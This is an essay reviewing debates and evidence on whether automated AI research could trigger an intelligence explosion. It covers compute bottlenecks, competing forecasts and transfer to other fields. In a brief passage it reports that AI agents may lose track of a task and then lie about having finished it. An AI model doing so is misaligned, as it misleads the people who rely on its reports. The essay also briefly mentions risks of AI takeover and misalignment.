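Research also needs chips for experiments, and a large population of AI researchers could produce ideas much faster than a company could test them. This compute bottleneck could hold back progress even after AI has taken over every human task.

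Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the limit on compute. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With labour nearly free, AI could check every experiment for bugs before it ran, pick only the most promising and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. It could also concentrate on methods that need less compute, such as improving the software around a finished model.

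But some experiments may have to be nearly as big as the biggest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, observe that better software does not help with these. It makes the experiments more efficient, but it also makes training the big model more efficient, so a company can run the same number of full-scale experiments for each big model as before. Eth and Davidson concede part of this in a note, accepting that tests on very small models may provide little information about much more advanced ones.

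How far thinking can replace experiments again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and compute. Enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, ten times as much labour with the same compute would multiply effective research effort by only 1.8, and unlimited labour would double it.

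Capping effort in this way breaks the feedback loop. A software explosion would still be possible, but only if each improvement made the next one easier to find (β below zero). Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate the elasticity, they studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If a company responds by using much more compute per employee, it is presumably able to substitute one for the other. Whitfill and Wu measured the strength of that response in two ways and got opposite answers:

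- **Counting raw compute**, the elasticity is 2.58. Labour and compute replace each other easily, and an explosion on fixed chips remains possible.
- **Counting experiments at the scale of the largest models**, it is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra labour without extra experiments then achieves almost nothing.

The results differ because full-scale experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper, since models grew faster than chip prices fell. The disagreement is therefore about what AI research needs, and more years of the same data might not resolve it.

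The data are weak. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company and in every year, because the news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI, that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

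Neither of the two 2026 analyses settles the question. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model. Cunningham and eight coauthors, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They also worry that some improvements in training help mainly at larger scale. Such progress would slow if the largest training runs stopped growing, however many researchers were working on it.

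How much a shortage of compute would slow progress probably varies with the kind of research. A team can test a faster way of running a finished model in minutes, on a few chips. A new model design may look good at small scale but fail at large scale. AI researchers short of compute would presumably turn to the first kind of work, and progress would continue there until the easy gains ran out.

### Putting numbers on the whole loop

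Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues have each tried to work out whether the loop as a whole is strong enough to sustain itself.

Tadepalli divides AI progress into efficiency, which is how much research each unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less compute for each. An explosion therefore requires a return above 1 on both.

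The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition barely does. The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The 49% also doesn't account for scarce experiments, which the model omits.

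The capability figure looks too optimistic. It rests on time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This holds only if AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, but a ten-minute decision about which project to abandon may be harder for AI than a day of programming. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of tasks, which excludes the expanding pie. If human work is harder to automate than the calculation assumes, Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck becomes much less secure.

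Cunningham and colleagues reduce the loop to a single threshold. They calculate that progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

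This is the best evidence that an explosion was not already under way by the middle of 2026, but it is fragile. The 9% is an average, and later points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight had brought 3% each, the last eight would have needed to bring about 15% each for a fourfold gain, and the loop would now be at the threshold. The 15% threshold also assumes an r of 1. The highest estimate of software progress implies an r of about 2.1, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below even the 9% average.

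Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" rather than steady acceleration, because AI is likely to help with some parts of model-building much more than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model uses only half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Progress speeds up while such gains last and slows down when they run out, unless AI has by then started to improve the other parts too. A spurt would look like the explosive model at first and like Amdahl's law later.

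### What would distinguish the models

Because of such spurts, a year of faster progress would not show which model is right. Companies have also been adding chips and staff, which could speed up progress without any feedback loop. The acceleration that METR has measured therefore fits more than one of the models.

Distinguishing an explosion from a fizzle requires comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of everything that goes into research. If efficiency doubled ever faster while a company's staff and chips stayed roughly constant, that would be strong evidence of an explosion. If efficiency kept up its pace only because the company kept adding staff and chips, that would point to a fizzle delayed by spending. Outsiders can't currently make this comparison because they don't know how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024, or how research budgets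 divide between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these. Tadepalli estimates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing every other input in the model would remove 24%.

Researchers could test for Amdahl's law by recording the human hours spent on each task in comparable projects with each new generation of AI systems. If coding time shrank to nothing while the hours spent choosing problems and interpreting results hardly changed, the overall speed-up would level off because of those two tasks. In the explosive model, the hours spent on them would fall too, perhaps after a delay.

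Testing the expanding pie model requires a different record, because the important tasks are ones that nobody has listed yet. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate. Anthropic's 378 categories of research work would be a good starting point, but Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, not the categories. Anthropic would also have to draw up a new list each time. If it graded the July 2026 categories again a year later, it might find that Claude led nearly all of them and miss a new set of human jobs. If human hours fell sharply on the old categories but not in total, that would point to an expanding pie.

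To test the compute bottleneck directly, Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares what they achieve. This would be expensive, though using AI agents in place of people would lower the cost. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve very little but doubling both would achieve a great deal, then a lack of chips would mostly limit what a large number of automated researchers could add.

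## Why evidence may not settle the experts' dispute

Even if companies ran all these tests and published the results, experts might still disagree. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can show in advance which of two clusters of views about automated AI research is right.

One group of experts expects rapid progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every domain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others set out this view in "AI 2027" and still publish forecasts as the AI Futures Project. They accept that current systems have serious weaknesses but see these mostly as problems that faster research would solve.

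People in the other cluster expect progress to be slower and to level off while AI still falls short of humans in at least some key areas. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known members. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They argue that training bigger models in a laboratory isn't enough to produce an AI that matches top humans at everything, and that such a system would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

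Still, they fit the report's description only loosely. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work, and leave people to control the AI and decide how to use it. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing over a long period rather than plateau, with effects that lag well behind.

### How each camp explains away bad news

Toner and colleagues argue, with an example for each side, that both views rest on assumptions that let people explain contrary evidence as temporary.

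At the time of the workshop, the best models were bad at operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, since the task seems so simple. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the problem is the software connecting the model to the computer, and that with better software the model's performance would quickly catch up with its underlying ability.

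In the other example, the evidence at first favours the fast camp. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and each newly automated task should help to automate the next. A sceptic can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check. If so, rapid progress through them only brings researchers sooner to the tasks that AI can't do. Progress hasn't stalled at such tasks so far, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because it could still stall later.

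Both replies are reasonable, and each implies a prediction. If the connecting software was the problem, better software should bring a sudden improvement. If AI is using up the easy tasks, automation should stall when they run out. But neither prediction has a date, so another year without a sudden improvement or a stall wouldn't refute either reply.

### How far a finding can move a belief

Suppose an observer gives the fast and slow views a 50% chance each, and then a company reports that AI writes even more of its code than last year. The report was 95% likely if the fast view is right. It was also likely, say 85%, if the slow view is right, because code is easy to check. The observer's confidence in the fast view therefore rises only from 50% to 95/(95 + 85), or about 53%, even though the fast camp predicted this result.

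Now suppose a result was 60% likely on the fast view and 20% likely on the slow one. The same calculation gives 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. The fast camp was less sure of this result than of the first, but it is much stronger evidence because the slow camp didn't expect it. About ten independent results of the weaker kind would have the same effect, but ten benchmark scores from the same new model are not independent.

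People who start out convinced change their estimates less. After the stronger result, someone who gave the fast view a 10% chance raises that to 25%, and someone who gave it 90% raises that to about 96%. The doubter would need four such results in a row to reach 90%. This assumes that the two people agree on the 60% and the 20%. In the report's examples they wouldn't, because each side has a reason to think that a result that seems to count against its view was likely under that view.

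### Forecasts that both camps share

After the workshop, the two camps wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. So a record score on one of those tests does little to show which camp is right.

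Failures at simple tasks, such as the report's mouse-and-keyboard example, are also a poor test of the dispute, at least for this decade. None of the five authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably handle a request like "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. They think an AI can succeed at such tasks on average and still fail in ways no travel agent would, such as losing track of the task and then lying about having finished it. The AI 2027 authors expect developers to fix these faults, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

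Even where the camps predict the same scores, they interpret them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they are supposed to. An AI could repair software faults in a test better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between test performance and real work but considers it smaller. It treats some tests, such as RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI R&D.

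The camps also agree on several points that don't depend on which of them is right. They think no one has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. They want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also support independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

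The essay does name one observation that would count heavily against the slow camp. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. These conditions are fair, but a government that waited for them to be met would have no time left to prepare.

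### Newman's two software projects

A more useful test would show a difference earlier. Steve Newman, who helped draft *When AI Builds AI*, proposed where to look for that difference when he wrote *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* for the newsletter Second Thoughts in November 2025. His essay explains why a growing share of automated tasks may be weak evidence that AI can automate whole projects.

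Newman compares two software projects. In 2005, Newman and two friends built Writely, which later became Google Docs, in about four months, or roughly one person-year of work. Each of them could keep the whole system in their head, and they dealt with problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for analysing the records that web applications produce, took dozens of engineers ten years, or about 100 person-years. Midway through, its largest customer left. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was processing a lot of data quickly and cheaply, and spent several years rebuilding the product around that.

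Newman says that the person who built Writely could not have led Scalyr. Scalyr was a larger project and required different skills, such as noticing that a month of seemingly unrelated faults had one cause. People learned these skills by working on it for years. An engineer who finishes one task has also learned something about the rest of the system, and twenty such lessons may lead the team to rethink its whole approach. If a separate AI agent does each task and its memory disappears afterwards, nobody learns those lessons.

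Newman then makes a rough forecast from METR's time horizons. In November 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take people about two hours, succeeding half the time. Reaching projects of 100 person-years would take about 16 more doublings. AI would get there around the beginning of 2035 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or in the early 2030s if it doubles every four. Newman concludes that OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would need a major breakthrough. At METR's more recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the 16 doublings would end in 2031.

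The weak point is the figure of 100 person-years. A reader with experience of language model research replied that most projects in that field last three to four months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The reader expected that by 2028 AI would automate projects that take two or three people three to six months. Such a project takes 0.5 to 1.5 person-years, so AI would need only nine to eleven doublings to reach it. At 131 days per doubling, AI would get there in 2029. The reader's date is still a little ahead of the trend, but much closer to it than Newman's.

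Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, raised another difficulty in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and task-tracking than any human team. That might let them manage a large project differently from any human team, without all the skills Newman describes. Losing the lessons Newman describes would also matter less if the agents had written them down.

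Evidence could at least count against Newman's argument, which implies that AI able to handle month-long projects will still have trouble with year-long ones. An almost immediate jump from week-long to year-long projects would be much more surprising on Newman's view than on the fast view. But METR's time horizons can't test this. As METR (2026) pointed out in January, all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

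Some members of both camps are now trying to produce better evidence together. Toner and Newman wrote *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) with Kapoor, Narayanan and 14 others. The paper is part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project whose members have a range of expectations about AI, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The members give agents long, realistic tasks rather than benchmark questions.

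### Forecasts that moved both ways

The fast camp has been more willing to revise its forecasts than a reader of the report might expect. When "AI 2027" came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November 2025 they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events since publication.

Greenblatt, another workshop participant, had seen good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have taken time horizons to eight hours by August. That didn't happen, and Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

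In spring 2026 the evidence still favoured the sceptics. Second Thoughts noted that, by the AI 2027 authors' own estimate, events were moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. But the speed-up AI gave to its own development was only 17% of what they had predicted. The second shortfall is more damaging because this speed-up drives everything that happens later in the scenario.

The forecasters had also lost confidence in time horizons, one of their main measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that these had "huge weaknesses" as a way to predict when AI would replace a company's programmers, because nobody knew what horizon that would require or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also used company revenue, but their predicted dates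 hardly changed.

### November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then tentatively attributed to AI about 80% of the company's current acceleration, which was roughly a doubling of its earlier pace. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

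Kokotajlo and his colleagues now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI systems that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and the others expected it later. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

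Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Becoming more confident in the fast view can still be reasonable after its model failed. If the same result had only a 1% chance under the slow view, an observer who started at even odds should now give the fast view 80%. The failure is a better reason to distrust the model's exact dates than to distrust the fast view itself. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the runs that matched the new estimate, the model predicted a superhuman researcher in February 2027, whereas simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

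Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each had contributed half, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total without faster growth in compute. If methods had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
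2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the help required is higher again, perhaps tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. If better AI keeps providing more help, and that help keeps producing better AI, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls that extrapolation naive. It assumes that the gains compound, but the explosive and fizzle models disagree about whether they do, so the extrapolation isn't evidence for the explosive model.

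Tadepalli, whose estimates of the feedback loop were close to the threshold, at first largely accepted METR's findings but then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but did not rule out more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would naturally give them more chips. If compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

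Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates, calculating that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. A survey of OpenAI's researchers implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. The survey doesn't capture the whole gain, because it compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, but 1.3 is still far below 12.

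The rest of the fast camp's case depends on AI going from automating AI research to doing everything else, a step METR did not examine. AI may be unable to take that step because it lacks data from other fields. Tadepalli argues that faster AI research is no reason for people who expected progress to stop there to change their minds.

### Who changed their mind

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, which doesn't sound like the report's slow camp. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take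 years unless someone reformed them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities have changed more than their conclusions. In the joint 2025 essay, they explained that they had said little about recursive self-improvement because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. A year later, measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement is the first item on their research agenda. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do when the task is open-ended. This matches the report's second example, and their first tests now support it with experimental evidence, since expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents had written.

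Others changed their forecasts more. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast little. His reason was that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying the same thing for months, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

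Toner and colleagues were too pessimistic about one kind of evidence. A measurement of how much AI speeds up research led well-informed people to change their forecasts within days, which was possible because some of them had already published numbers. It also undermined the camps' shared forecast that partial automation would not speed up research dramatically, since Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as dramatic. AI 2027 has also abandoned the shared expectation that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

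The measurement is still open to dispute, though. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up drops from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The largest changes in forecasts came mostly from people who already took an intelligence explosion seriously. The workshop's pessimism about settling the dispute with evidence has held up so far on whether fast research leads to superintelligence, or to rapid change outside AI companies.

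The new forecasts have dates, so they will be easier to test than the old arguments. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and without a deliberate slowdown, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about something it considered likely. If agents' papers start to pass expert review before then, Kapoor and Narayanan will have to explain how agents crossed the chasm they described.

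## Whether AI that can do AI research can do much else

Tadepalli doubts that AI able to automate AI research could also do everything else, and participants in the CSET workshop had disagreed about this too. Some thought it self-evident that systems able to automate AI research fully would be good at most other work, from materials science to running a corporation. Others thought the systems would fall far short until somebody paid to gather data from each new field and adapt them to it.

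Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to how much data an AI system needs to learn a new task and how much of the work in a field is slow trial and error.

### How much practice a new job takes

Sample efficiency is how little data a system needs to learn a new task. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the example of driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data to train their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's whole life counts as practice.

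The gap in language is larger still. By adulthood a person has heard and read roughly 200 million words, while companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, though it is about 50,000-fold at the low end of the range for training data.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues in reply that the 30 hours people take to learn to drive leaves out about two decades of general training. Patel has a better comparison, which allows for that earlier training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to pick up another programming language, but a fully trained model still needs worked examples and scoring guides from hundreds of experts for each new skill.

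Making models bigger would not close the gap. In the standard formula, a model's error at predicting text is

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. A bigger model shrinks only the middle term. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data to reach the same error. Matching people would therefore take a new way of learning, and Patel says AI companies plan to have automated AI researchers find one. Human researchers have made little progress on this so far. An analysis of training methods from 2019 to 2025, which OODA Loop summarised in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attributed most of the gains to better data, though it tested only fairly small models.

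"Last-mile" data is data specific to one real job. OpenAI, for example, sent engineers to work with farmers in Iowa as part of a collaboration with the tractor maker John Deere. A model trained on every agriculture textbook may still have no data on what those farmers did in a wet spring and how the crop turned out. AI companies produce this kind of data about their own research every day, so they could automate AI research completely and still lack the data to automate farming.

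Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the data needed to train AI doesn't exist for most jobs. The internet is full of descriptions of negotiating or managing a company, but it has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Training on the descriptions is like teaching a program chess from commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is the work. Reed concludes that even a huge gain in sample efficiency is useless where there is nothing to learn from.

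That conclusion seems too strong. A system that needed only twenty examples could collect them in its first week on the job, so the delay would be short. Reed replies that researchers shut inside a data centre couldn't tell which learning methods were best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. But AI companies have customers in many industries who bring them real problems, although the companies don't always have the right to train on those problems.

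### When each trial has to wait for the last

In serial experimentation, each trial must finish before anyone can design the next, so thinking harder at the start doesn't remove the need to wait for results. For example, a battery chemist changes the fluid inside a cell, charges and discharges the cell for months, and chooses the next fluid after seeing how the first one wore out.

Suppose a project like this takes ten rounds, each with two months of thinking and a four-month trial, for a total of 60 months. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster, each round needs only about 15 hours of thought, but the trials still take 40 months. The project then takes 40.2 months, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast as before. Amdahl's law applies here too, with physical trials as the limit instead of human work.

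AI could save more time by choosing trials well enough to need fewer of them. If five rounds were enough, the project would take about 20 months. AI could also start later trials before earlier ones finish. If every trial has two possible results, the team can run both possible second-round trials alongside the first. But the number of trials doubles with each round, so running all ten rounds at once would take 1,023 trials instead of ten. The AI would also have to determine beforehand what to try after every possible result.

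Simulation avoids the wait where it works. Developers already train many robots in simulated worlds, and synthetic data can sometimes make up for poor sample efficiency. If an accurate simulation replaced nine of the ten battery trials, the project would take little more than four months. "Self-driving" laboratories, in which robots carry out the experiments, help less in this example. They cut the time between trials, but each cell still takes four months to wear out.

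Reed doubts that simulation will go far, because someone has to know whether the simulation is right. The people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. For some tasks, Reed adds, the answer depends on choices that people haven't made yet, such as whether they will buy a new product. This argument is persuasive about markets and politics, but less so about batteries, whose behaviour follows from physics and chemistry even when nobody can yet calculate it.

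### Weeks or years of warning

In a hypothetical case, an AI company fully automates its research in January. By April its systems have designed a model that learns a new job from a few examples and can practise most physical work in simulation. Outsiders notice little because the company uses the model only internally until June. Once it is released, thousands of businesses can put it to work within weeks, and so can a hostile government that steals a copy. Everyone else has had five months to prepare, but only if they knew in January that the company had automated its research.

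Now suppose the systems are just as good at AI research but learn other jobs slowly. In June the company's AI is the best in the world at AI research but mediocre at chemistry. To improve its chemistry, the company has to find partners, collect their data and wait for trials to finish, then do much the same for farming and medicine. The battery project alone takes more than three years. Toner and colleagues point out that such a lag could leave time for new policies and other responses. Governments could watch what happened in the first industries and write rules before AI reached the rest.

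Because the fast outcome needs both conditions, there is reason to expect delays in many fields. Even a system that learns from very little data may have to wait for trials.

Reed infers that policymakers may be wrong to focus on how companies use AI internally. But the delay protects people only from harms that require new data or physical trials. An AI system that excels at writing and debugging code already has most of what it needs to break into computers.

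### Mathematics, codes, drugs and the economy

Events in 2026 give some idea of what AI can do outside AI research. The models involved were built largely under human direction rather than by fully automated AI research, so these events are only indirect evidence of what their successors could do.

In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. So AI can help produce major discoveries outside AI research. But mathematics has neither of the obstacles to transfer, because a system can generate its own practice problems and check a formal proof without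 waiting for an experiment. Alpöge also guided the approach until close to the end, so the proof is weak evidence that AI can choose a research direction by itself.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) describes no immediate threat to the public and withholds the methods, so outsiders can't judge how much the models did without help. Here too, researchers can check an attack mathematically or try it on a computer. Repairs take longer. Both companies brought forward their move to newer standards, but only to the first half of 2027. In this field the delay works against governments, because an attacker could use a weakness long before everyone had replaced the affected software.

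Biology lies somewhere between mathematics and farming in how much of the work is physical. In August, the Institute for Progress noted that current models can design working virus genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about fixing complex laboratory procedures. These abilities are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is good only at code. But AI can practise answering questions about an experiment more easily than running one, and only a laboratory test can show whether a designed virus works.

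The delay is clearest in medicine. Insilico Medicine gave the first patient rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, in a Phase 3 trial, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Faster thinking can't shorten the time it takes to see whether patients' lungs get worse. The law requires the trial however the drug was found, and even a perfect drug designer would have to wait just as long, so the trial doesn't test how well AI learns. It also doesn't yet show whether rentosertib works, or how much more quickly AI could find the next candidate.

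In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI across the economy "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that gain comes from spending on AI rather than using it. The weak productivity gains fit the view that skill in AI research transfers poorly, but they fit equally well with the explanation closest to Kapoor and Narayanan's view, that models are capable but most businesses have barely begun to use them. Use is spreading in science. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that researchers acknowledge using language models in 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review). These acknowledgements don't show that the research went any faster.

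### How quickly models learn now

Several groups measured learning directly in 2026. One test, ARC-AGI-3, uses simple games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. In March, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while frontier AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* show the top score rising to 7.78% in early July, 30.16% later that month and almost 100% in September.

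The September model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also learned from less experience than people did. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, with a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. The result refutes the claim that language models can't learn anything unfamiliar quickly, but not Patel's figures, which include everything a model reads before it starts to play. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

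Other gaps may close just as suddenly. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96.1%. At that point, a model could be excellent at coding and still very poor at examining images carefully. Nobody has published results on this test for later models.

In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance measured learning over longer periods. They chose 18 tasks on which models started with similar scores and recorded how much each model improved in two hours. A model from April 2026 improved about eight times as much as one from September 2025, and the overall trend was a doubling roughly every three months. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of six fresh two-hour runs, so the agent was learning from its earlier attempts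 and not just benefiting from more tries.

This is the strongest sign of improving sample efficiency, but the tasks ran on computers and gave quick feedback. In one task, an agent reconstructed the analysis of a gravitational wave. It submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours, and 27 of them noticeably improved its best score. At four months per attempt, as in the battery example, the same number of attempts would have taken about 75 years.

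Agents are much worse at carrying lessons from one job to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents that kept their earlier work were 24 points ahead of agents that started afresh, but by the deadline they were only 1.2 points ahead. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often failed to reuse what they had learned, and that special memory systems did worse than leaving the earlier work in the text the model reads.

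The broadest test of learning on the job is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which covers 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would score about the same, so the totals don't clearly show that the agent improved as it went. Later levels may have been harder, though, which could hide some improvement.

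Better training methods could reduce the amount of last-mile data needed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained models on two hard-to-grade tasks and got nearly the full benefit with as little as a twentieth of the expert feedback. A language model stood in for the expert, so the saving with real experts is unknown. Automated AI researchers could plausibly find more such improvements, which would shorten the delay even if every industry still had to supply some data.

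Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated. Better learning is hard to distinguish from more training on the test's subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies hadn't trained their models for those conditions. A company could run a cleaner test by keeping one field out of its training data and counting how many examples each new generation of models needs to learn it.

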